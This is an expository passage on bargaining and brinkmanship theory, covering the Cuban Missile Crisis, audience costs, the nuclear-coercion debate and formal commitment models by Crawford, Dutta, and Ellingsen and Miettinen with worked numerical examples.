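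This caution kept the crisis from escalating, but it also weakened the pressure on Khrushchev. On October 26, he privately offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Dixit and colleagues think that the gentle enforcement of the quarantine then encouraged him to ask for more, as did a newspaper column in which Walter Lippmann suggested trading the missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey. On October 27, Khrushchev publicly demanded that trade.

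The Americans did not know how close Khrushchev already was to yielding. The Presidium had decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war. By October 25, it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but it had also agreed to look for a better deal. That search was still prolonging the crisis on October 27, when some of its most dangerous incidents took place.

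### October 27

On Saturday, October 27, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Moscow had not intended this, but a local commander had interpreted his orders too broadly. The Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, had separately ordered Cuban gunners to fire on all US aircraft over the island, and refused when the Soviet ambassador asked him to withdraw the order.

The American chain of command had similar problems. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis. Dixit and colleagues report that, without Kennedy's knowledge, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points and into range of Soviet radar. Khrushchev responded only with a protest.

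The best-known incident involved B-59, a Soviet submarine that the US Navy challenged near the quarantine line on October 27. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a crew member, said at a 2002 conference in Havana that three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

Dixit and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 account by the historian Serhii Plokhy. In Plokhy's version, the captain, Savitsky, wanted the torpedo ready, but then calmed down and surfaced the submarine. It was night, and American aircraft dropped flares to take photographs. The crew thought they were under attack, and Savitsky ordered an emergency dive and told his men to prepare the torpedo. A signal officer had become stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, so Arkhipov was still outside and saw an American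 destroyer signal an apology. He went below and told Savitsky, who canceled the order.

Orlov spoke forty years after the event, and his account and Plokhy's disagree about what prevented a launch. Orlov says the crew's procedure gave one officer a veto, which he used, while Plokhy says the outcome depended on a searchlight blocking a hatch. In both accounts, the decision lay with men aboard the submarine and not with either government. The Americans did not know about the torpedo, so, like a locked steering wheel that the other driver cannot see, it added to the danger without putting pressure on them to yield.

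By contrast, both sides knew about the loss of the U-2 over Cuba, and it hardened opinion in ExComm. The US military was already preparing for an air strike on Monday or Tuesday, and ExComm expected an invasion to follow. Kennedy still had time to make another offer.

### The secret trade

That evening, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles and bombers and allowed verification. It would also remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey a few months later, but this part of the offer would lapse if the Soviet Union mentioned it in public. Kennedy wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours and warned of "drastic consequences" otherwise.

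This was the closest Kennedy came to an ultimatum, but it was private, so he could have extended the deadline without publicly backing down. The Jupiters were obsolete, and the United States already wanted to replace them with a submarine, but Turkey valued them as a sign of prestige and of America's commitment to defend it. Secrecy allowed Kennedy to give them up without appearing to trade away an ally's protection. The promise not to invade gave Khrushchev a public reason to withdraw, since he had said the Soviet missiles were there to defend Cuba.

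On October 28, Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's announcement that he would dismantle the missiles. He had apparently decided to back down before Kennedy's message reached him, so the message probably reinforced his decision more than it caused it. The governments then argued over verification and the bombers and did not complete the deal until November 20.

### How great was the danger?

Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent on the day the quarantine began. According to another account, he later put it between one in three and even. Ellsberg, who served in a working group during the crisis, had thought it was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He reasoned that the United States was so far ahead in nuclear weapons that Khrushchev had to yield. He accepted the higher estimates after learning how much control the leaders had been losing.

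Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a thirteen-day game of chicken. Each day, both leaders choose whether to concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that rises every day and reaches 100 percent on the last. Each leader knows how much he fears war but not how much his opponent does. Leaders with the most to lose concede early, so each day without a concession makes it more likely that the opponent is tough. In a 2019 version of the model, the probability of nuclear war got as high as 60 percent.

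That figure is much higher than the 1.5 percent in Powell's example, probably in large part because the assumptions differ. Powell's states can quit at any level of risk, whereas these leaders can concede only once a day and face certain disaster on the thirteenth day. The model also allows for leaders who would rather have a war than lose. If one leader in ten were like this, both sides would have such a leader in one crisis out of a hundred, and neither would ever concede. The Presidium's early decision to avoid war suggests that Khrushchev was not such a leader. That decision did not remove the risk of an accident at sea or in the air, a risk that historians can describe but cannot measure reliably.

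### Public threats and audience costs

A leader can also bind himself by making a threat in public. In a 1994 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that citizens punish leaders who escalate a crisis and then back down. He called this penalty an *audience cost*. It is a form of revoking cost, and in his model it grows as the crisis escalates. A leader who would not fight has reason to avoid this penalty, so an opponent learns more from a public threat than from a private one. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage because their citizens can punish leaders more easily.

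In the earlier example, an audience cost of 2 lowers the payoff from yielding from 0 to −2 and raises the critical risk from 10 to 30 percent. An audience cost of 9 raises it to 100 percent, because yielding is then as bad for the leader as disaster. If both leaders have reached this point, neither has any reason to yield, and their public threats collide.

The evidence that audience costs work this way in real crises is weak. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out. But respondents in such experiments read about a clear threat, and Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders prefer ambiguous ones. They also argued that citizens care more about the policy than about whether a leader's actions match his words. Marc Trachtenberg examined about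 a dozen great-power crises in a 2012 article and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. In the same year, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reported that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states.

Kennedy worried that a weak response would hurt his party in the congressional elections that November. Yet he avoided a public deadline and hid his most embarrassing concession, so voters could not punish him for it. Khrushchev faced no free elections, but he still lost support by backing down. When the Presidium dismissed him two years later, Cuba was one of the main charges against him.

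### Does nuclear coercion work?

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats can achieve anything beyond self-defense. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, summarizes the dispute. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, two leading skeptics, used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states make gains by threatening others. They argue that such threats are not credible because the target might retaliate, and because even an attack on a country without nuclear weapons would do the attacker enormous political, economic and social harm. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although its opponent there had none.

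Defenders of nuclear coercion reply that brinkmanship requires people to believe only that events might get out of hand, not that anyone would attack deliberately. Richard Betts, who studied nuclear crises, thought that this theory required leaders to maximize risk, which they seldom do. Powell answers that leaders need not be reckless. They may hate each increase in risk and still accept it because they think retreat would be worse.

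Counting successful threats may not settle the argument. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that it is hard to choose which cases to study and to know what would have happened otherwise. If Powell is right, a state with clearly greater resolve gets its way without a crisis, so a list of crises leaves out its easiest successes. Sechser's own *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues that greater military power leads states to make riskier demands, which are more likely to fail. A low success rate could therefore reflect ambitious demands as well as weak threats. These arguments make the skeptics' evidence less conclusive, but they do not show that nuclear threats work.

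In Cuba, the United States made the Soviet Union remove weapons that it had already installed, which is usually harder than deterring a government from acting. The United States also made concessions and had conventional forces ready to attack. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if, among other things, it has a conventional option that can succeed without excessive escalation. The quarantine only partly met this condition, because it could stop new missiles from arriving but could not remove those already on the island. An air strike or invasion might have removed them, but at a much greater risk of nuclear war.

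Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded that US officials believed nuclear war could begin without a deliberate decision, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to influence the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that they practiced brinkmanship, but weaker evidence that it made Khrushchev yield, because he also had reason to fear losing a conventional battle in Cuba.

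## Crawford's 1982 model: demands that may be costly to withdraw

A leader who makes a public demand often learns only afterward how severely voters would punish him for retreating, if at all. The economist Vincent Crawford used this uncertainty to explain why bargains fail in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). It was the first formal model of Schelling's idea that bargaining is a struggle between parties to commit themselves. The model shows that two rational parties who know the odds can still end up bound to incompatible demands, although both would have preferred a deal.

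### Two stages

In the first stage, each party decides whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand, without seeing the other's choice. If the demands are compatible, the parties have an agreement. If not, each privately learns its revoking cost. In the second stage, both decide at the same time whether to stand firm or back down. A party that backs down alone accepts what the other's demand leaves and incurs its revoking cost. If both back down, they receive a compromise that Crawford fixed in advance. If both stand firm, they reach an impasse and get nothing.

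A demand in this model is an attempt at commitment that may fail. It succeeds if the cost of revoking it turns out to be so high that the party would rather stand firm. When the parties choose their demands, they know only how likely each possible cost is.

Crawford first let the revoking cost take any value within a range, but that version was too hard to solve. He then assumed that the cost is either zero or so high that backing down is never worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the cost is high. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) changes only the outcome when both parties back down, so that each takes what the other offered and they share the remainder equally. This removes the need for a preset compromise and preserves Crawford's main results. The calculations below use Dutta's version.

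### Why both sides accept the risk

Suppose that a union and an employer are dividing $100, and that each has a 20 percent chance of a high revoking cost, independently of the other. The union leader's cost is high if his members would vote him out for retreating, and zero if they would not care. Each side demands $60, which leaves $40 for the other. Before any revoking costs, the second stage has these payoffs, with the union's listed first:

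| | Employer backs down | Employer stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Union backs down | $50, $50 | $40, $60 |
| Union stands firm | $60, $40 | $0, $0 |

This is a game of chicken, except that a party with a high revoking cost will always stand firm. Consider a union whose revoking cost is zero, facing an employer who will back down unless its own revoking cost is high. If the union stands firm, it gets $60 with a probability of 80 percent and nothing otherwise, or $48 on average. If it backs down, it gets $50 with a probability of 80 percent and $40 otherwise, which also averages $48. Because the averages are equal, the union is willing to back down, and so is an employer in the same position.

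The $60 comes from setting these two averages equal. If both parties demand a share z of the total, the condition is

(1 − q)z = q(1 − z) + (1 − q)/2

which gives z = (1 + q)/2. If both asked for more than this, a party with no revoking cost would do better by standing firm against an opponent who backs down whenever it can.

When each side demands $60, both back down in 64 percent of cases and split the money equally. In 32 percent, one side is stuck and the other gives way. In the remaining 4 percent, both are stuck and they reach an impasse. Each side gets $48 on average, $2 less than it would get from a certain equal split.

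Neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. If the union expects the employer to demand $60, it can secure $40 by asking for no more than that. Asking for $50 brings an average of $43.20, and asking for $60 brings $48. If it asks for $70, the employer stands firm even when revoking would cost the employer nothing, and the union's average falls to $32. Both would be better off if both asked for $50, but either side would lose by lowering its demand alone.

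### Why an equal split fails when high costs are unlikely

Crawford found that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when the chance of a high revoking cost is low enough, although one might expect collisions to be hardest to avoid when commitments are likely to bind. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium carries this risk whenever q is below one half.

To see why, start with the union and the employer both asking for $50, and let the union raise its demand to $60. The consequences depend on the revoking costs:

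- If both costs are high (4 percent), the union loses the $50 it would have had.
- If only the union's cost is high (16 percent), the employer gives way and the union gains $10.
- If only the employer's cost is high (16 percent), the union backs down, takes the $50 on offer and is no worse off.
- If both costs are zero (64 percent), both back down and the union gets $55, a gain of $5.

On average, the union gains $2.80. A raise of only $2 would have lost the union money on average, because any incompatible demand brings the same 4 percent risk of losing everything. The raise must exceed about $4.17 to make up for that risk. It must also be small enough that an employer with no revoking cost still prefers to back down.

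The same reasoning undermines every other exact division when q is below one half, because the party with the smaller share can gain by asking for more. The whole amount is lost only if both costs are high, which happens with probability q². The party that raised its demand gets it in full with probability q(1 − q), which is larger than q² because q is below one half. When commitments rarely bind, a party that cannot withdraw its demand will usually face an opponent who can.

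At q = 0.6, the risk is large enough to protect an equal split. Suppose the union asks for the whole $100 and the employer gives way whenever it can. The union would then average $48, less than the $50 it could have had safely. But the equilibrium with incompatible demands also survives at high values of q, and it becomes much more wasteful:

| Chance of a high revoking cost | Each side's demand | Chance of an impasse | Each side's average | Can an equal split last? |
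|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $55 | 1% | $49.50 | No |
| 20% | $60 | 4% | $48 | No |
| 40% | $70 | 16% | $42 | No |
| 60% | $80 | 36% | $32 | Yes |
| 90% | $95 | 81% | $9.50 | Yes |

In the last row, each side demands $95, leaving the other $5. Holding out for a 10 percent chance of $95 is better than accepting $5, so neither gives in first. Crawford left open whether disagreement could be an equilibrium in his own version when high costs are likely. Gori and Villanacci showed in 2011 that it could.

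The theorem is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Some risk is unavoidable when high revoking costs are rare, but it is small in this equilibrium, at one in ten thousand if q is 1 percent. When high costs are common, the parties can avoid the risk, but they lose far more if they don't. The model does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. Two parties who could talk beforehand would have good reason to choose an equal split over the outcome in the last row.

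### Revoking costs that both sides know in advance

The risk disappears if both parties know their revoking costs before making demands and the cost rises with the size of the concession. In Muthoo's model of this case (*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, 1996), each party announces the share it wants and can later accept less at a cost. A formula based on Nash's theory of bargaining determines the division. Under certain assumptions about the costs, the model has a single equilibrium, in which the parties reach an efficient agreement. A party's share rises with its own marginal revoking cost, which is the added cost of conceding slightly more.

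Dutta (2012), in *Bargaining with revoking costs*, replaced the formula with Crawford's second stage, in which each party stands firm or backs down. The parties still make exactly compatible demands. If their demands were incompatible and the union was going to back down, it would have done better to ask for the smaller amount at the start and avoid the revoking cost. If both were going to stand firm, either could have gained by accepting the other's offer at the start. Crawford's parties cannot plan this way because they do not yet know which of them will be able to retreat.

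Higher revoking costs still matter, because they affect who gets what. In the simplest case, each party i loses kᵢ dollars for every dollar it concedes. Dutta's thesis, *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), shows that the parties' shares, z₁ and z₂, must then satisfy

k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 + k₂)/k₁

If both parties lose a dollar for each dollar conceded, either may get anything from a third to two thirds of the total. If the first party's cost rises to $3 per dollar conceded and the second's stays at $1, the first party's share must be between 60 and 80 percent. If both costs are $10, each party gets between about 48 and 52 percent. Raising one party's cost shifts the division in its favor, as Schelling's claim about weakness would suggest. Raising both costs narrows the range of possible divisions.

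Extreme divisions fail because a greedy demand leaves the other side too little to make backing down worthwhile, which strengthens its commitment. Suppose each party loses a dollar for every dollar it concedes, and the union expects to get $80 and leave the employer $20. The employer can demand $45 instead. Backing down would then mean conceding $25 to accept $20, a net loss of $5, so the employer will stand firm. The union can still accept the $55 on offer and pay $25 for revoking its demand, which leaves it with $30 instead of nothing, so it backs down.

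Even when the costs of revoking a demand are known, some bargaining procedures can lead to inefficient outcomes. In a 2005 model that Dutta's thesis discusses, Leventoglu and Tarar let parties with known costs take turns making offers after their demands clash. They found that the parties avoid all waste only in the limit where they lose nothing by waiting.

### Revoking costs that become public after the demands

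In Crawford's model, neither party ever learns the other's cost of backing down, so private information may cause the impasse. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, a fuller version of Dutta's paper from October 2011, examines what happens if both costs become public after the parties make their demands but before either decides whether to back down.

This often happens in politics. Dutta's main example is the dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When they stated their demands, nobody could be sure which side the public would support. Rallies, polls and news reports soon showed that Hazare had an unprecedented following, so he would have lost credibility with a great many people by retreating. The government had less sympathy to lose and eventually backed down.

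Publicity alone does not solve the problem. If costs are still either zero or more than the whole amount, both parties demanding all $100 is an equilibrium for any value of q. At q = 0.2, the chance of an impasse is again 4 percent. When both costs are zero, the parties are in an ordinary game of chicken. If by convention the employer always yields in that game, the union averages $80 overall and the employer $16. The employer cannot do better by demanding less, because under the convention it yields regardless of how much either side demanded.

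Private information prevents this equilibrium. A party that cannot tell whether its opponent can back down has to weigh the current offer against the chance that the opponent will do so. Demanding more is therefore riskier, because a worse offer gives the other party more reason to stand firm.

An impasse can also occur if both parties know they will face the same revoking cost but not how high it will be. In Crawford's model, each party took the risk in the hope of being stuck while the other was free, which cannot happen when the cost is shared. If both demand everything, an impasse follows whenever that cost is high. Dutta again gives the probability as q², but a single event now binds both parties, so it should be q. In the example, the risk rises from 4 to 20 percent.

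Two further changes together remove the impasse in the shared-cost case. The cost can now take any value from zero to more than the whole amount, and each party observes it with a very small error. Suppose the union has demanded $80 and the employer $60, so backing down would give the union $40 or the employer $20, before subtracting the cost. If the shared cost is above $40, both stand firm. Between $20 and $40, only the union gains by backing down, so it does. Below $20, either could gain by backing down, and without the small errors any convention might decide which of them does.

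The errors determine which side backs down. If the union observes a cost just below $20, it must allow for the possibility that the employer observed one just above $20 and will certainly stand firm, so the union backs down. The employer expects this and also stands firm at slightly lower costs, and the same reasoning then applies at each lower cost down to zero. As a result, only the union ever backs down, because it asked for more.

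Each party then wants to make the smaller of two incompatible demands. The union would do better to ask for $55 and force the employer to retreat, but the employer has the same incentive to undercut the union, so no pair of incompatible demands is stable. Dutta proves that if the parties do not choose their demands at random, disagreement does not occur for any distribution of the shared cost that satisfies some smoothness conditions.

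If the two costs are independent, Dutta rules out disagreement only when high costs are sufficiently common. For any given level, each party's cost must be at least as likely to exceed that level as it would be if all values were equally likely. As in Crawford's model, low revoking costs may leave an impasse possible. The agreement result also depends on the small errors. In one of Dutta's examples, disagreement is still possible when the shared cost varies continuously and both parties observe it exactly.

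Ellingsen and Miettinen, whose 2008 model appears in the next section, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They give each commitment a fixed chance of taking hold, regardless of what either side demands. Dutta objects that whether a party stands firm should depend on what it would get by yielding.

### Several rounds of demands

Most negotiators can try again after an impasse. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this by letting the parties make new demands in each round. Revoking costs are known and rise with the size of the concession, but a party incurs them only if it backs down within a round, not if it asks for less in the next one. Dutta justifies this by arguing that the public notices an explicit concession more than a quiet change of position. In talks with the United States between 1985 and 1988, Canada publicly claimed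 sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago, which left its negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round, they in effect retreated by sidestepping the sovereignty question.

In every round of an equilibrium, the parties either make demands that add up to exactly what is available or make incompatible demands and both stand firm. Neither party incurs the cost of revoking a demand, because a party that expected to back down would have asked for less. These costs affect the outcome only by determining what would happen if a party departed from the equilibrium. When demands collide, the parties lose a round, but they eventually agree on a division that wastes nothing except the time already spent.

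Dutta distinguishes bargainers who know each other well from those who do not. The first group will not follow a course of play if both parties would do better on another that they expect to follow in different circumstances. They agree immediately, however high their costs of revoking a demand. Bargainers who do not know each other well may take a while to agree. They start with extreme demands and moderate them over time, because a party will accept a reasonable offer now unless a better agreement is close.

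The delay cannot be too long in equilibrium. If agreement is far off, an impasse is worth little, and a party becomes willing to bear the cost of revoking its demand to settle now. Its opponent can then gain by making a somewhat milder demand that forces this concession.

Higher revoking costs weaken this limit. Suppose each party values an agreement 10 percent less for every round it waits, and bases its choices only on the round number and the current demands. Dutta's formula allows a delay of up to 3 rounds if conceding a dollar costs a dollar, and up to 17 rounds if it costs $10. An equal split of $100 is worth about $36 to each side after 3 rounds, but only about $8 after 17. Steeper costs narrow the range of possible divisions, but they also allow the parties to lose more value to delay before they agree.

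### How the option to retreat affects collisions

In the earlier game with irrevocable demands of 60 or 40, each party asked for 60 one time in three, and one bargain in nine failed. In Crawford's setting with q = 0.2, both ask for 60 every time, but only one bargain in 25 fails. Being able to retreat leads the parties to demand more, but it also saves most of the bargains that those demands put at risk. As high revoking costs become more likely, fewer bargains are saved, and at q = 1/3 one in nine fails, as in the earlier game.

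The size of each side's cost of retreating also matters. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes two governments that stir up public opinion before negotiating over territory. If retreat would be very costly for both, they will probably reach a stalemate. If the costs are moderate, the government with the lower cost will probably give way. Like Fearon, Muthoo expects this to favor democratic governments.

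All of these models treat an impasse as a missed gain, but a failed ultimatum may start a war. Suppose that an impasse in the $100 example also does D dollars of damage to each side, and that high revoking costs are still large enough to bind the parties. Greater damage makes an opponent with no revoking cost more willing to yield, so it also makes a bold demand more attractive. Starting from an equal split at q = 0.2, a party that demands the whole $100 gains 22 − 0.04D on average if D is at least 100. Fear of a collision makes the equal split stable only when the damage exceeds $550, more than five times the amount in dispute.

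## Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model: cheap commitments that sometimes fail

In Crawford's model, parties whose demands clash can still choose to back down. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) removes that choice. Each negotiator can try to bind himself at a small cost, and chance determines whether the attempt holds. If the cost is low enough and attempts sometimes fail, both sides try to claim everything, even when they know a collision is likely.

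### The game

Two negotiators divide a pie of size 1. Without seeing the other's choice, each either stays flexible or pays a cost c to attempt a commitment to some share. An attempt holds with probability q, independently of what happens to the other side's attempt. A negotiator whose attempt fails is as free as one who never tried, but he has still paid c. There are three possible results:

- If neither is committed, they divide the pie by a default rule, which the calculations below take to be an equal split.
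- If only one is committed, he gets the share he demanded and the flexible side accepts what is left.
- If both are committed to incompatible demands, they reach an impasse and get nothing.

The default represents the outcome of ordinary bargaining. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey chapter in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's *Bargaining* (2022), Miettinen allows the default to be any division that wastes nothing.

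Most of the 2008 results rely on *iterated strict dominance*, which, unlike equilibrium, does not require the negotiators to predict each other's strategies correctly. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the opponent does. A rational negotiator never uses a dominated strategy, and an opponent who works this out can then discard further strategies of their own.

Commitments to half the pie or less are eliminated first, because staying flexible always does better by at least the cost of commitment, c. If the opponent is flexible, a flexible negotiator gets half anyway. If the opponent is committed, a flexible negotiator gets everything the opponent has not claimed, and no commitment can improve on that.

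Every remaining demand is for more than half the pie, so any two of them are incompatible, and a moderate demand no longer protects against a collision. Since a flexible opponent will accept whatever is left, a negotiator who attempts a commitment might as well claim the whole pie. Each side therefore has only two strategies left, waiting or claiming everything.

### Commitments that never fail

If q = 1, these two strategies form a game of chicken. When the opponent waits, a player gets 1 − c by claiming everything and a half by waiting. When the opponent claims everything, a player gets nothing by waiting and loses c by also claiming everything.

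Three outcomes remain. In two of them, one negotiator takes the whole pie and the other waits. In the third, both choose at random between claiming everything and waiting. Each claims everything with probability 1 − 2c, which makes the other indifferent between the two, so the chance of a collision is (1 − 2c)². If an attempt costs 1 percent of the pie, the chance of a collision is about 96 percent, and each side can expect to gain only 1 percent of the pie.

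In this random equilibrium, cheaper commitments lead to more collisions. But the negotiators can still avoid collisions if they have a way to settle who will give in, such as a convention or a difference in rank.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

Now suppose that an attempt fails one time in ten. These are the average payoffs before subtracting c, with A's listed first:

| | B waits | B attempts |
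|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| A attempts | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.095, 0.095 |

If both attempt a commitment, both attempts hold 81 percent of the time and neither negotiator gets anything. Only A's attempt holds 9 percent of the time, which gives A the whole pie, and only B's holds another 9 percent. In the last 1 percent, both attempts fail and the negotiators split the pie. A therefore averages 0.09 + 0.005, or 0.095 of the pie. If A waits instead, A gets half the pie the 10 percent of the time that B's attempt fails, for an average of 0.05.

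As long as c is below 0.045, A does better by trying, whether or not B tries, and the same is true for B. The game has changed from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma. If both try, each gets less than the 0.5 they would get if both waited.

The general condition follows from asking when A's attempt makes a difference. Suppose B is trying to claim everything. If B's attempt holds, A gets nothing whether A is committed or not, so A has nothing to lose from a collision. If B's attempt fails and A's holds, A gets the whole pie instead of half. That happens with probability q(1 − q) and is worth an extra half, so trying is worthwhile if

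c < q(1 − q)/2

If B waits, the gain from trying is larger, at q/2 − c. Below this limit, both sides therefore try. This is the only outcome that survives, and it leads to a collision with probability q².

In an early draft, *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2010) explain that even small loopholes in the opponent's commitment invite a negotiator to bet on being the only one who succeeds. A perfectly reliable commitment can make the other side yield, whereas one that holds 99 percent of the time may provoke a counter-commitment. At q = 0.99 and c = 0.001, attempting commitment against a rival claim has an expected payoff of about 0.009, compared with 0.005 for waiting. If both sides attempt it, the chance of a collision is 98 percent.

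The averages at q = 0.9 match those in Crawford's setting. An equal split could also last there, but not in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

### What a lower cost changes

Solving the condition for q shows that both sides are sure to try to commit when q lies between (1 − √(1 − 8c))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 8c))/2.

| Cost of an attempt, as a share of the pie | Both sides try if q is between | Chance of a collision at the top of the range |
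|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% and 72% | 52% |
| 5% | 11% and 89% | 79% |
| 1% | 2% and 98% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% and 99.8% | 99.6% |

If an attempt costs more than 12.5 percent of the pie, the range disappears. As the cost falls, the range widens in both directions to include devices that seldom work, which add few collisions, and the most reliable devices, which cause the most.

For a given device, however, the cost matters mainly through whether it exceeds the limit. At q = 0.9, the chance of a collision stays at 81 percent if c falls from 4 percent of the pie to almost nothing. Raising c from 4 to 5 percent turns the game back into chicken. One side may then wait while the other tries to commit, which avoids a collision. If both choose at random, the risk is still 79 percent, so a small cost makes a peaceful outcome possible but not likely. A cost of 20 percent lowers the risk in the random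 equilibrium to 31 percent.

The 2 in the condition comes from the equal default. If the default gives one side a share d, that side is willing to attempt commitment against a rival claim only if c is below q(1 − q)(1 − d). With a default of 80 to 20 and q = 0.9, the favored side stops trying once an attempt costs more than 1.8 percent of the pie. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume a low positive cost, but how low it must be depends on q and the default. Their most extreme prediction, almost certain conflict, requires a commitment device that is nearly perfect and nearly free. In a survey in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, Miettinen concedes that almost perfect commitment power seems just as unlikely as the perfect kind.

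### Collisions that do additional damage

Colliding is worse than giving in when it leads to a war or a long strike rather than a lost sale. Suppose that a collision also does damage D to each side, measured as a multiple of the pie's value, and that attempts to commit cost almost nothing. Attempting to commit against a rival claim is then worthwhile only if D is below (1 − q)/(2q). A side therefore holds back only if the damage exceeds twice the value of the pie when q = 0.2, or about 6 percent of it when q = 0.9.

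Above that level the game is chicken again, and in its random equilibrium the chance of a collision is 1/(1 + 2D)², regardless of q. If the damage equals the value of the pie (D = 1), the chance is 11 percent, compared with 81 percent when a collision does no damage and q = 0.9. If the damage is ten times the value of the pie, the chance is about 0.2 percent. The q² result therefore applies to dangerous disputes only when commitments are fairly unreliable, which at D = 1 means q of at most 1/3.

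### Why an attempt would fail by chance

The model treats q as a fixed property of the commitment device, which suits devices that outside events can undo. In an example from Miettinen and Vanberg's 2024 working paper, *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, a government publicly justifies its position in climate talks by its emissions per person. New measurements then show its emissions are higher than it thought, which gives its negotiators an excuse to reconsider. A commitment can also fail because the message announcing it does not get through, a possibility Schelling raised.

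The assumption fits less well when a leader weighs up whether to retreat, as Dutta objected. With a fixed q, a demand for everything is as likely to hold as a demand for 60 percent, so nothing discourages a negotiator from claiming the whole pie.

### Seeing the other side's attempt first

The negotiators in the 2008 model also choose without seeing each other's choices. Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019), whose work Miettinen reviews in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, let one side see the other's attempt to commit before deciding on its own. The side that moves first then demands less, leaving the other a share it does not want to risk.

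At q = 0.9 and a negligible cost, the first negotiator has to leave the second slightly more than 5.5 percent of the pie to deter it from committing. The second could still try to claim everything, but it prefers to wait because it would gain only if the first attempt failed, and would lose its 5.5 percent if both commitments held. The first negotiator then expects about 0.9 of the pie and the second about 0.1, slightly more than the 0.095 each would expect if both committed blindly. This remedy needs a fairly reliable device. At q = 0.2, no demand worth making would deter the second negotiator, because the first attempt will probably fail.

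The second negotiator must see the first's attempt at commitment and exactly how much the first demanded, but doesn't need to see whether the attempt succeeded. Miettinen points out that if the second observes the demand with some error, the collisions return, by an earlier theorem of Bagwell's on commitment in games. This is because a first mover has little to gain from moderating its demand if the other side cannot reliably see that it has done so.

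### Free commitments and the defense of a fair share

Two results from 2009 seem to contradict this. Renou, and then Bade, Haeringer and Renou in *Bilateral Commitment*, studied commitments that are free, permanent and certain to hold. They found that adding such commitments to a game leaves its existing equilibria in place. In bargaining, both sides can commit to their default shares, which add up to the whole pie, as in Nash's demand game, so nothing is wasted.

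Commitment works as a defense here, because a negotiator who is bound to take half cannot be pushed below half. Unreliable commitments weaken this defense but don't always destroy it. Suppose both sides can commit to half at no cost. A negotiator who instead claims everything gains only if his own attempt holds and the other's fails, and he loses his half if both hold. The expected gain and loss are equal when q, the probability that an attempt holds, is 1/2. Above that threshold, which is the same as in Dutta's version of Crawford's model, an equal split can survive as an equilibrium.

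A small cost of commitment removes this protection. If the opponent has committed to half, a negotiator can get the other half by staying flexible, and he saves the fee. Each side would therefore rather not pay to defend itself, but a claim to everything succeeds against an undefended opponent. Even when commitment is free, staying flexible is never worse than committing to half and is sometimes better. Ellingsen and Miettinen can therefore rule out the defensive commitment at zero cost too, by excluding strategies that are never better than another and sometimes worse. The pessimistic result follows from that exclusion, but without it the equal split can still be an equilibrium when q is at least one half.

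A defensive commitment may be worthwhile if the parties will bargain again. Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who divide a new pie in every period, with their last successful division as the default for the next. Commitments always hold. If past deals did not affect the default, nobody would commit to less than the whole pie, as in the 2008 model. Because they do, a player who stays flexible may lose more than the current pie, since the opponent may take all of it and make that division the new default.

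Pei shows that equilibria then exist in which both sides commit to half in almost every period, if they are patient and commitment costs are low. Each side still occasionally claims everything or stays flexible, which gives the other a reason to keep making costly commitments to defend its share. These lapses become rare as the cost falls and patience grows, so lower costs help in these equilibria. But worse equilibria also exist, including some in which both sides nearly always claim everything once the default has become very unequal.

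### Commitments that wear off

In the 2008 model, a collision permanently destroys the pie. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's second model, published in 2014, negotiations can continue indefinitely after an impasse. A commitment can decay at random in any period, and a negotiator whose commitment has decayed may make a new one.

The negotiators start with incompatible commitments and wait. As soon as one side's commitment decays, they reach an agreement. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, because each side accepts the losses from delay in the hope of outlasting the other. The winner no longer takes everything, since the loser could go on waiting. The division is more equal when commitments decay quickly.

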